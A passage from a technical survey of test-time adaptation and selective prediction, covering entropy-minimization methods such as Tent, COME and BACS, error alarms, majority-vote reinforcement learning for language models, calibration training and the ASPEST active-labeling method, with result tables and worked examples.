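| TinyImageNet-C | 76.7% | 61.9% | 68.5% | 98.1% | 60.9% |

The filter prevents the damage, but after 50 rounds the model is at most about one point more accurate than one that only updates its normalization statistics, with no gradient steps to minimize entropy.

The AUROC of 0.583 was measured on a model whose error had grown to more than twice that of the unadapted model, so it does not describe a short run of Tent. The comparison also omits the original model's confidence, which is available to anyone computing the change because they must keep that model. The new score may succeed partly because it detects disagreement between the two models, since the probability of *c* falls when the adapted model switches to another class.

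Lee and colleagues also tested the confidence change on streams where half the images showed house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the right answers, the confidence change accepted 40% of the wrong answers and house-number images, compared with 92% for top probability. They do not report coverage at a fixed error rate. A threshold of zero on the confidence change would need no target labels, but its selective error is unknown.

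### Conservative entropy minimization

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, replace Tent's loss with one that allows the model to remain unsure. Ordinary class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits (1.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 3.5) both give a top probability of 73.1%. COME treats larger logits as stronger evidence. For *K* classes with logits *f*<sub>k</sub>, let *S* be the sum of e^(*f*<sub>k</sub>). The model's belief in class *k* and its overall uncertainty are

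*b*<sub>k</sub> = (e^(*f*<sub>k</sub>) − 1) / *S* and *u* = *K* / *S*

and together they add up to 1. The first pair of logits gives beliefs of 0.57 and 0.11 and an uncertainty of 0.33. The second gives 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. COME lowers the entropy of all *K* + 1 values, so it can move weight to the uncertainty instead of to a class.

The new entropy alone hardly helps, because pretrained models usually start with far more belief than uncertainty. COME therefore also blocks the part of the gradient that would lengthen the vector of logits. At a fixed length, two logits can differ by at most √2 times that length, so the maximum confidence is lower for inputs with weak evidence. For example, the logits (1.5, 0.5) have a length of 1.58, which limits the top probability to 90%, while (4.5, 3.5) can still exceed 99.9%. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, Tent reached 52.8% accuracy. The new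 entropy alone gave 52.7%, the length constraint alone 60.9%, and both together 61.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured error detection, reporting the share of right answers that a system rejects at the threshold that rejects 95% of the wrong ones. If this share is *r* and accuracy is *a*, coverage at that threshold is (1 − *r*)*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*), where the second term is the accepted errors. The last two columns use this formula. SAR is a later method based on entropy minimization.

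| Method | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 67.5% | about 16% | about 19% |
| Tent | 52.8% | 70.1% | about 18% | about 13% |
| Tent with COME | 61.2% | 66.5% | about 22% | about 9% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 66.7% | about 20% | about 11% |
| SAR with COME | 64.2% | 63.8% | about 25% | about 7% |

Tent made error detection slightly worse, but it answered more inputs than the unadapted model, with a lower selective error, because accuracy rose by 13 points. COME's advantage also comes mostly from accuracy, since the share of correct answers that Tent with COME rejects is only one point lower than the unadapted model's. These coverage figures are rough because they combine averages over 15 kinds of corruption. Tent's results varied widely across the corruptions, and under snow its accuracy fell from 24.5% to 10.5%. Finding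 the threshold that rejects 95% of errors also requires the test labels, so none of these figures measures coverage at a threshold fixed in advance.

COME does not improve error detection in every setting. On images with moderate noise, adding COME to Tent raised the share of correct answers rejected from 63.2% to 64.7%. When half of the inputs came from unknown classes, COME lowered this share in all five tests, in one case from 71.9% to 64.3%.

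### An ensemble close to its training solution

Zhou and Levine's method, Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift (BACS), adapts ten networks that start from different random weights and averages their probabilities. If half of the networks assign a probability near 100% to "cat" and the other half do the same for "dog", the average is about 50% for each class. The system can then abstain, even though each network is overconfident.

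Each network minimizes its entropy on target inputs plus a penalty for moving away from its training solution:

loss = α · average entropy + Σ (θ<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>)² / (2*s*<sub>i</sub>²)

The values *m*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> are the mean and spread that training gives for the weight θ<sub>i</sub>, and α sets the importance of entropy. The penalty for changing a weight is larger when its spread is small. This penalty allows BACS to update the whole network without access to the source data. Without the penalty, such updates could reduce accuracy to nearly zero on many ImageNet-C corruptions.

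In the table, the confidence gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The CIFAR-10-C results are for the highest severity, and the ImageNet-C results are averages over all five levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Confidence gap | ImageNet-C accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, one network | 84.3% | 11.2 | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Tent, ten networks | 87.3% | 2.9 | 62.4% | 10.1 |
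| BACS | 87.8% | 3.0 | 63.0% | 8.3 |

Most of BACS's gain in accuracy comes from averaging ten networks, and the penalty adds less than one point. On ImageNet-C, averaging widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an engineer could not reuse a threshold by assuming that the two are equal. The main results do not include AURC or coverage at a fixed error rate. Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging independent networks improves ranking. This suggests that BACS would also rank errors better than a single adapted network, but the networks they studied were not adapted.

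The penalty can also prevent useful changes. In a transfer from house numbers to MNIST digits, BACS did worse than the same method without the penalty.

### Small batches and changing class frequencies

A model that assigns every input to the same class with probability 1 has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so adaptation can end in this kind of collapse. In the two-class example, a long stream of inputs from the first class would keep raising β until inputs from the second class were also assigned to the first. After a complete collapse, confidence is close to 1 on every input, so the system answers all of them at any ordinary threshold, and with 1,000 equally common classes, 99.9% of the answers would be wrong.

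Small batches make the normalization statistics noisy. When Lee and colleagues cut the batch size on TinyImageNet-C from 64 images to 8, Tent's error rose from 67.5% to 94.8%, above the unadapted model's 76.7%. With their filter, the error rose from 60.3% to 73.8%. Tent's error also ranged from 63.8% to 99.5% depending on the learning rate, which an engineer has to choose without target labels.

Batches dominated by one class cause a related problem. If every image shows a dog, standardizing the batch removes features that all dogs share, which the classifier may need. Some networks avoid this by normalizing each image separately, but entropy minimization can still make them collapse. *Beyond Entropy* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows accuracy.

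| Network and stream | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | DeYO | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one image per batch | 30.6% | 21.5% | 35.6% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50, changing class frequencies | 30.6% | 22.8% | 39.5% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50, mixed corruptions | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| ViT, one image per batch | 29.9% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| ViT, changing class frequencies | 29.9% | 47.3% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 63.0% |
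| ViT, mixed corruptions | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

Tent did worse than no adaptation in four of the six cases. SAR skips inputs with high entropy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes how SAR also steers the model towards a flat area of the entropy loss, where small parameter changes make little difference. DeYO also selects inputs by how the model's predictions change when the image is transformed.

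ReCAP, the method of Hu and colleagues, changes the loss as well. They found that in difficult streams the model often gives different predictions to inputs with similar features, so their gradients conflict. ReCAP therefore considers a region around each input's features, described by a normal distribution whose spread comes from about 500 source images. Its loss is based on

average entropy in the region + λ · average divergence from the input's own prediction

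where the divergence measures how much predictions within the region differ from the prediction at its center. Minimizing the sum makes predictions both confident and consistent among neighbors. ReCAP uses formulas for upper bounds on both terms, so it needs no sampling and takes only about 5% longer than Tent. The main results report accuracy only. Greater confidence across a whole region could also hide errors that neighboring inputs share, so higher accuracy does not establish better ranking.

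Adaptation that is stable over a short stream can become unstable later. Zhang and colleagues ran SAR through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without resetting it and with its automatic recovery from collapse switched off. Its accuracy was at most 3.1% on each of the last six corruptions. Adding COME raised average accuracy over the stream from 30.4% to 65.1%. It also reduced the share of correct predictions rejected, at a threshold that catches 95% of errors, from 80.8% to 65.7%.

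### An alarm for rising error

An engineer can also monitor the model and stop adaptation when it fails. AETTA, described in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), estimates accuracy during adaptation from how much runs disagree when different parts of the network are switched off. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) provides an alarm with a limit on false alarms, though the limit depends on an assumption about the model's uncertainty.

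The alarm tracks the running error, the average error of the successive models on the batches they processed. It goes off when a lower confidence bound on the running error exceeds an upper bound on the original model's source error plus a tolerance, such as 5 points. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the engineer can check it after every batch. In the experiments, the total probability of a false alarm was at most 20%.

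To estimate the error without labels, the method flags every input whose uncertainty, one minus the top probability, exceeds a cut-off. By simple counting,

error = share flagged − right answers flagged + wrong answers not flagged

where all terms are shares of the inputs. Only the first is observable in the target domain. The method replaces the other two with the share of source inputs that are right but flagged:

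error ≥ share flagged in the target domain − right answers flagged in the source domain

This holds if the share of target inputs that are classified correctly but flagged is no larger than the same share in the source domain plus the share of target inputs that are misclassified but not flagged. Suppose the source error is 10%, the alarm level is 15%, 4% of source inputs are classified correctly but flagged, and the model flags 30% of target inputs. The estimated lower bound on the target error is 30% − 4% = 26%, which triggers the alarm. But if 18% of target inputs are classified correctly but flagged and 2% are misclassified but not flagged, the true error is 30% − 18% + 2% = 14%, so the alarm is false.

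Because Tent lowers the model's uncertainty over time, a fixed cut-off would flag fewer and fewer inputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new cut-off after each update by running the current model on 1,000 labeled source examples. Monitoring requires this source data, although Tent does not.

They tested the alarm with four adaptation methods, including Tent and SAR, on ImageNet, yearbook portraits and satellite images. It stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photos and on the satellite images, where error rose but remained below the alarm level. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, it went off in fewer than 25 steps. It also detected a collapse that they caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate. The assumption held in most cases after an initial period, but checking it requires target labels.

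The running average can delay an alarm. If the error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 143 batches to pass 15%, even without any allowance for sampling error.

The method also monitors error over all inputs rather than selective error. If adaptation leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the wrong answers more confident, selective error can rise without triggering an alarm. Even for error over all inputs, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is reliable, because the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed ones.

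## Question answering models trained on unlabeled target questions

A question answering system can learn from unlabeled target questions. If the training makes more of its answers correct, the maximum possible coverage rises, but actual coverage also depends on how the training changes the system's confidence.

### Answer spans as pseudo-labels

*Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (Ye, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adapts SQuAD-trained models while they answer a stream of unlabeled questions. Its benchmark, ColdQA, contains corrupted questions, questions in other languages and the five target datasets that Kamath and colleagues used. The model answers each batch before learning from it. It marks an answer by choosing start and end positions in the passage, so training treats these as two classification problems and averages their losses. Entropy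 minimization then works as it does for images. The other simple option is to train on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own most probable positions.

A model that learns from its own answers may never recover once they get worse. Online imitation learning (OIL), the method of Ye and colleagues, therefore starts with two copies of the source model, a teacher and a student:

1. The student answers the batch for the user.
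2. The teacher chooses its own answer to each question, which becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The student trains on these pseudo-labels, skipping any to which it gives a very low probability.
4. Each teacher weight becomes α times its old value plus 1 − α times the student's weight, with α set to a high value such as 0.99 or 1.

The slow update keeps the teacher close to the source model. The student's loss also includes a correction meant to offset biases the teacher learned on SQuAD.

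Averaged over ColdQA, test-time adaptation did about as well as methods that make a model more robust before deployment, such as adversarial training. Combining the two gave a clear further gain. OIL was less sensitive than the simpler methods to its settings and to changes in the stream. But ColdQA scores every answer by exact match and word overlap, so these results do not show that coverage rises at a fixed error rate.

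*Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning* (2023) names poor pseudo-labels and forgetting as the main weaknesses of this kind of adaptation. OIL's filter removes some poor pseudo-labels, but it keeps confident mistakes that the two copies share, and the student then becomes more confident in them.

### Synthetic target questions

An engineer who has target documents but few target questions can generate training questions. Dua and colleagues tested this on systems that retrieve passages and then use them to answer the question. The source data came from Wikipedia, and the seven target datasets covered biomedicine, programming, news, Japanese law and other subjects.

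Synthetic data made without target labels raised the word-overlap score (F1) by up to about 15 points. In a second method, a language model was given a handful of labeled target examples and wrote similar sentences, which were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. For example, "Another name for tetanus is lockjaw" becomes a question with the answer "lockjaw". This method raised F1 by up to about 24 points. The answers to these questions are also pseudo-labels, because the generated sentences may be false.

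The gain depended on the kind of shift. Dua and colleagues classified each dataset's shift by checking, on 100 labeled target examples, whether the source model's probabilities for passages and answers were more informative than a uniform guess.

| Kind of shift, in their terms | Datasets | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| None | SearchQA | little gain from either method |
| Inputs or answers, but not both | Quasar-S, Quasar-T, BioASQ | synthetic data without target labels |
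| Both | CliCR, NewsQA | synthetic data based on a few target examples |

The classification depends on the source model as well as the dataset. SearchQA counts as unshifted here, but it was the dataset where Kamath and colleagues' BERT model did worst and gained the most from target labels. Dua and colleagues trained on different source data, including fill-in-the-blank questions, and their system retrieved its own passages.

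Their results are F1 scores over all questions, without abstention. The 100 labels for the shift test could instead be used to check an abstention threshold.

### Majority votes as rewards

With current language models, the pseudo-label usually comes from a vote. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, trains a model on unlabeled questions as follows:

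1. Sample many answers to each question. Zuo and colleagues used 64.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model so that samples with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On question A, six samples give the right answer, 12, and four give different wrong answers. On question B, six samples give a wrong answer, 7, three give the right answer, 9, and one gives 4. The average reward is 0.6 on both questions. Each majority sample's reward is 0.4 above the average and each other sample's is 0.6 below it, so the updates favor 12 on question A and 7 on question B equally strongly.

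He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how the majority's share grows. If a share *p* of the model's samples gives the majority answer, the best response to the current rewards changes it to

*p*′ = *p* · *r* / (*p* · *r* + 1 − *p*), where *r* = e^(1/β)

and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *r*, while a single gradient step in practice goes only part of the way. The table uses *r* = 2.

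| Full updates | Majority share, both questions | Right samples, question A | Right samples, question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 11% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 3% |

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, that share approaches 100%, even when the answer is wrong.

### Gains in accuracy

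Zuo and colleagues tested each model on the same questions they trained it on. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of single samples before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
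| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were much smaller on GPQA's science questions than on mathematics problems. Some of the largest gains may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller share than of the medium ones. Training raised this to 71.2% and shortened the average response from about 2,340 tokens to 620, so the model probably also learned to finish its solutions and state an answer.

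Training can help even if most of the pseudo-labels are wrong. When wrong answers are scattered, few of them match the wrong pseudo-label, and the rest correctly receive a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. But Question B's wrong answers are mostly the same, so only one of its ten samples, the one that answered 4, receives the same reward as it would with the true answer as the label.

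TTRL can also raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority votes. On AMC, the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above that level. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed majority. He et al. observed that training on one question can change the answer to another. They trained a small model on six problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy that mostly favored wrong answers, and the model still learned to solve two problems outside the training data.

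These results all concern accuracy. Even where it triples, they do not show that a system can answer more questions at a fixed error rate.

### When the majority is wrong

Drawing more samples makes a majority-vote pseudo-label more reliable only if the model already favors the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong pseudo-label. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may produce a majority that differs from the most probable answer. If a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is wrong 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 2% of the time with 101. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% with 101.

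Wang and colleagues therefore make training more cautious on questions with a weak majority. Their method matched or beat the strongest earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only answers with a strong consensus and adds negative labels for others. A simple reward for confidence can raise confidence while accuracy falls. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with two levels of voting that must both support an answer. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods of this kind still depend on how often an answer occurs. None of these filters can recognize a strong majority that is wrong, and Wang and colleagues note that doing so generally requires outside supervision.

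When the training set is large, accuracy eventually falls. He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. It first kept pace with a model trained on the true answers, but later its accuracy dropped while its agreement with its own majority answer kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, this happened after about 1,000 steps. The collapse did not occur with small datasets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to how updates on one problem affect the others, and finds that it grows with the size of the training set.

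A model that avoids the collapse can still become overconfident on individual questions. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, again rewarding low entropy, its most probable answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference.

### What this does to abstention

TTRL raises the share of samples that agree, which is a common confidence score. Suppose a system gives the majority answer only when at least 80% of its samples agree. Before training, it abstains on both questions in the example. After two full updates, it answers both and gets one wrong.

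The ranking can survive at first, because doubling the odds on every question keeps the questions in the same order. But it soon becomes hard to see in a small sample. For example, if two questions have majority shares of 60% and 90% before training, ten samples contain on average six and nine majority answers, which is an easy difference to notice. After four full updates, the shares are 96% and 99.3%. The probability that all ten samples agree is then 66% for the first question and 93% for the second, so both will usually have the same score. An engineer can keep the original ranking by recording the votes before training starts.

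*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in models that earlier research had trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems using majority votes. Confidence, scored as the average probability of a response's tokens, rose in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
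| MATH-500 | 60.6% → 78.2% | 91.1% → 96.2% | 30.5 → 18.0 points |
| AMC | 42.5% → 57.2% | 91.2% → 95.2% | 48.7 → 38.0 points |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% → 12.1% | 91.1% → 94.3% | 77.3 → 82.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% → 7.5% | 91.2% → 93.7% | 77.8 → 86.2 points |

Calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell on the two easier tests only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns against interpreting such a fall as better calibration. Even if the trained model had 100% confidence in every right answer on AIME 2024, its confidence in wrong answers must have averaged at least 93%. These figures do not show whether the ranking changed.

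### AUROC before and after training

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues does measure the ranking. The models output a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer, and training adjusts both the answer and the confidence. The first version rewards the majority answer and sets the target confidence to 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The second version, test-time calibration learning (TTCL), also rewards the majority answer but sets the target confidence to the answer's share of the votes. For the majority answers in the ten-sample example, the target is 1 in the first version and 0.6 in TTCL.

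Each cell gives the value before training, after training with binary targets and after TTCL.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 59.4% / 74.4% / 77.8% | 0.703 / 0.698 / 0.910 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% / 26.7% / 28.3% | 0.652 / 0.574 / 0.856 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 8.6% / 10.9% / 10.6% | 0.705 / 0.688 / 0.848 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 9.6% / 11.0% / 10.5% | 0.703 / 0.554 / 0.744 |
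| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 62.8% / 72.5% / 80.6% | 0.651 / 0.735 / 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 21.7% / 31.3% / 30.8% | 0.642 / 0.744 / 0.882 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 9.6% / 15.5% / 14.8% | 0.624 / 0.553 / 0.752 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.8% / 14.0% / 15.3% | 0.596 / 0.553 / 0.798 |

With binary targets, accuracy rose in all eight cases, but AUROC fell in six, including all four with factual questions. TTCL raised both accuracy and AUROC in all eight. Small differences mean little, because AMC has 40 problems, AIME 30 and each factual set 200, with eight responses per question. Zhang and colleagues also report a different AUROC after TTCL for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, 0.816, in their main results.

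They do not report coverage at a fixed error rate, but it can be roughly estimated from accuracy and AUROC by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. At the best threshold for a 20% error target, Qwen3-4B's estimated coverage on AMC would rise from about 26% to 79% with binary targets and to 97% with TTCL. The rise to 79% would come entirely from higher accuracy, since AUROC did not improve. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the same model's coverage would stay at about 1% or less in every version. The real figures could differ considerably because stated confidence takes few distinct values.

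### Votes as targets for confidence

TTCL avoids the feedback between agreement and confidence by storing each question's vote shares before training and using them as targets. After every pass through the questions, it blends the latest shares into the stored ones with a weight of 1%. In the last of ten passes, the original votes still make up about 91% of the target. Without the stored shares, Zhang and colleagues found AIME questions on which the samples converged on a wrong answer while confidence rose towards 1.

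They also tested TTCL under a domain shift. They first trained Qwen3-8B on labeled mathematics problems to answer correctly and with well-calibrated confidence, then applied TTCL to unlabeled factual questions.

| Target questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.8% → 3.9% | 79.6% → 30.9% | 0.591 → 0.712 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 18.2% → 20.8% | 82.4% → 43.4% | 0.676 → 0.771 |
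| Natural Questions | 12.6% → 15.0% | 86.2% → 44.0% | 0.658 → 0.863 |
| HotpotQA | 14.1% → 18.4% | 77.7% → 47.6% | 0.696 → 0.772 |
| TriviaQA | 25.7% → 29.3% | 86.2% → 72.0% | 0.691 → 0.823 |

The better ranking would increase coverage, but low accuracy limits the gain. On Natural Questions, even with a perfect ranking, the model could answer only 19% of the questions at a 20% error target, up from 16% before TTCL. If we assume two normal curves, actual coverage at the best threshold would be about 4% on Natural Questions and 10% on TriviaQA, up from less than 1% on each before TTCL.

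It is unclear how much of the better ranking requires training. Zhang and colleagues tested TTCL on the same questions it had trained on, for which the original model had already produced 32 votes each. Those vote shares could be used directly as a confidence score, but the researchers did not compare TTCL with this option. They did compare it with asking the untrained model whether its answer is true. For Qwen3-8B, asking the untrained model gave a mean AUROC of 0.81 on four mathematics tests, compared with 0.87 for TTCL.

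Vote shares are also poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right when a model repeats its mistakes. If nine of ten samples give the same wrong answer, TTCL trains the model to state a confidence of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues prove that replacing the true chance of being right with the vote share changes the training objective by at most twice the average difference between them, but measuring that difference requires labels. On Natural Questions, the mean confidence after TTCL was still almost three times the accuracy, so a threshold on stated confidence would accept far more wrong answers than the confidence implies.

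## ASPEST: active selective prediction with a small labeling budget

ASPEST (active selective prediction using ensembles and self-training) uses a small labeling budget to improve both a classifier and its confidence score. Labels from the target domain can reveal mistakes that a model repeats with confidence and that its own votes cannot detect. Chen, who also led the work on self-training ensembles, introduced the method with colleagues, along with the problem it addresses, active selective prediction.

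### The problem

An operator has a source-trained model, a fixed pool of *n* unlabeled target inputs and a budget of *M* labels. The work has three stages:

1. Choose *M* inputs from the pool and have people label them.
2. Use these labels to update the classifier and its confidence score.
3. Answer or abstain on each of the other *n* − *M* inputs. People handle the abstentions.

Active learning means choosing which inputs to label, normally to get the highest accuracy over all inputs. In active selective prediction, the labels must also help the confidence score separate right answers from wrong ones.

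People label *M* inputs and handle the ones the system abstains on, so their total workload is *n* minus the number of inputs the system answers. Labeling reduces this workload only if the system then answers more inputs than before, even though it has *M* fewer to answer.

Chen and colleagues report AUACC and coverage at the best threshold. They usually calculate coverage as a share of the *n* − *M* unlabeled inputs, and the figures below follow this convention unless they refer to the whole pool.

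### Choosing uncertain or diverse inputs

Uncertainty sampling requests labels for the inputs with the lowest confidence, the highest entropy or the smallest margin, which is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Diversity sampling chooses inputs that differ from one another. Its k-center version repeatedly picks the input farthest from those already chosen.

A classifier with one feature *x* and two classes shows the weakness of each approach. The gap between its logits is *w*(*x* − *b*), where *b* is the boundary between the classes and *w* sets how quickly confidence grows with distance from *b*. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and uncertainty sampling selects inputs at −0.1 and 0.1 for labeling, which turn out to belong to different classes. To give both labels a probability of 90%, training has to raise *w* to 22. An input at 0.5 then gets a confidence of 99.998%, but no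 nearby labels show whether its predicted class is right.

If diversity sampling selects the inputs at −1 and 1 for labeling instead, a *w* of 2.2 is enough, and the classifier's confidence at 0.5 is 75%. But any boundary between −1 and 1 separates the two labeled inputs, so the classifier may misclassify many of the inputs between them.

Chen and colleagues found both problems when they adapted a model trained on MNIST digits to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 100 labels. The table shows percentages. All methods except ASPEST update a single model, and CLUE and BADGE combine uncertainty with diversity. The last column gives the gap between each method's AUACC and the best possible selector's AUACC, which is *a*(1 − ln *a*) for a model with accuracy *a*.

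| Method | Accuracy | Errors with confidence 1 | AUACC | Gap to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 45.3 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 17.0 |
| Highest entropy | 45.8 | 36.8 | 65.9 | 15.7 |
| Smallest margin | 58.1 | 13.2 | 76.8 | 12.8 |
| k-center | 32.7 | 0.04 | 48.8 | 20.4 |
| CLUE | 55.2 | 9.5 | 73.2 | 14.9 |
| BADGE | 56.6 | 8.4 | 76.1 | 12.7 |
| ASPEST | 71.8 | 0.1 | 88.8 | 6.8 |

Errors with a confidence of 1 are especially harmful because they pass even the strictest threshold. None of the single-model methods based on uncertainty reached 90% accuracy at any coverage. The k-center method did, but only at 2.5% coverage. It avoided errors with a confidence of 1 but had the widest gap to the ceiling. Its low accuracy may account for part of that gap. Labeling 100 random images gave an AUACC of 74.1, higher than k-center, CLUE and the methods based on lowest confidence and highest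 entropy.

The k-center results may understate how well diversity sampling can work. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) shows that the method's success depends on how it measures distance between inputs. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities instead of raw features worked better on all but one dataset, where the model's predictions were close to random when there were very few labels. The MNIST model might have the same problem at first, since it gets only 25% of the house numbers right.

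### The algorithm

ASPEST chooses uncertain inputs to label because these raise accuracy most. To limit overconfidence, it uses self-training and averages the outputs of many checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training.

1. Make five copies of the source model and train each for another 1,000 steps on source data in a different random order. Every 200 steps, run the current checkpoint on the whole pool and add its class probabilities to a running average for each input.
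2. Calculate the margin of each unlabeled input from its average probabilities. Buy labels for the *M*/10 inputs with the smallest margins.
3. Clear the averages. Train each model on all the target labels bought so far and on source data, with equal weight on the two average losses. Every five epochs, or passes through the target labels, add the current checkpoint's outputs to the averages.
4. Find the pool inputs whose highest average probability is at least 0.9 but less than 1. Draw a random subset of these, no larger than 10% of the pool, and use their average probabilities as pseudo-labels. Train each model on them for 20 epochs, again together with source data, and keep updating the averages.
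5. Return to step 2 until ten rounds are complete.

The class with the highest probability in the final averages is the answer, and that probability is the confidence score. The source data in steps 3 and 4 keeps the models from overfitting to a few target labels and from forgetting what they learned before.

The invented figures below follow one photo of a house number. For simplicity, each average has only four checkpoints.

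| Checkpoint | "1" | "7" | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1, first | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Before round 1, second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Before round 1, third | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Before round 1, fourth | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Average before round 1** | **0.60** | **0.35** | **0.05** |
| Round 1, first | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Round 1, second | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Round 1, third | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
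| Round 1, fourth | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Average in round 1** | **0.93** | **0.06** | **0.01** |

The margin before round 1 is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. If enough other photos have smaller margins, people label those instead. Training on those labels makes the models more confident that this photo shows a 1. After three checkpoints the average probability of "1" is 0.91, and the fourth raises it to (3 × 0.91 + 0.99)/4 = 0.93. This average is between 0.9 and 1, so the photo can enter self-training with the pseudo-label (0.93, 0.06, 0.01).

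The pseudo-label lowers the last checkpoint's probability for "1" from 0.99 towards 0.93, whereas an ordinary pseudo-label would set the target to 1 and push the probability higher. The difference matters most when the photo actually shows a 7. Self-training then still teaches the wrong digit, but with less confidence, so a strict threshold is more likely to reject the prediction.

### House numbers with up to 1,000 labels

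The largest gains came on the shift from MNIST to SVHN. The table shows coverage at 90% accuracy, which was 0.1% without target labels for both the single model and the five-model ensemble.

| Method | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, random labels | 0% | 51.5% | 75.6% |
| Five models, random labels | 24.7% | 69.0% | 83.7% |
| Five models, smallest margins | 21.6% | 77.8% | 92.8% |
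| ASPEST | 52.1% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

Chen and colleagues give the headline result as a coverage of 94.9%, which is the same result as the 98.7% in the table but measured over the whole pool. People label 1,000 of the pool's 26,032 images, and ASPEST answers 98.7% of the remaining 25,032, or about 24,707. People handle the other 1,325 images, including the 1,000 they labeled. With five models and margin sampling alone, they would handle about 2,815.

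A single model trained with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen images already reaches 75.6%, so most of the rise from 0.1% does not depend on ASPEST. Abstention also contributes little to the rise. After adaptation, ASPEST's classifier gets 89.2% of the unlabeled images right, so it needs to abstain on very few to reach 90% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also compare ASPEST with active learning that answers every input. With margin sampling, a single model reaches 82.3% accuracy, below the 90% target. The fairer comparison lets that model abstain, in which case it meets the target at 82.2% coverage.

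### Smaller gains on other shifts

The other tests covered seven shifts:

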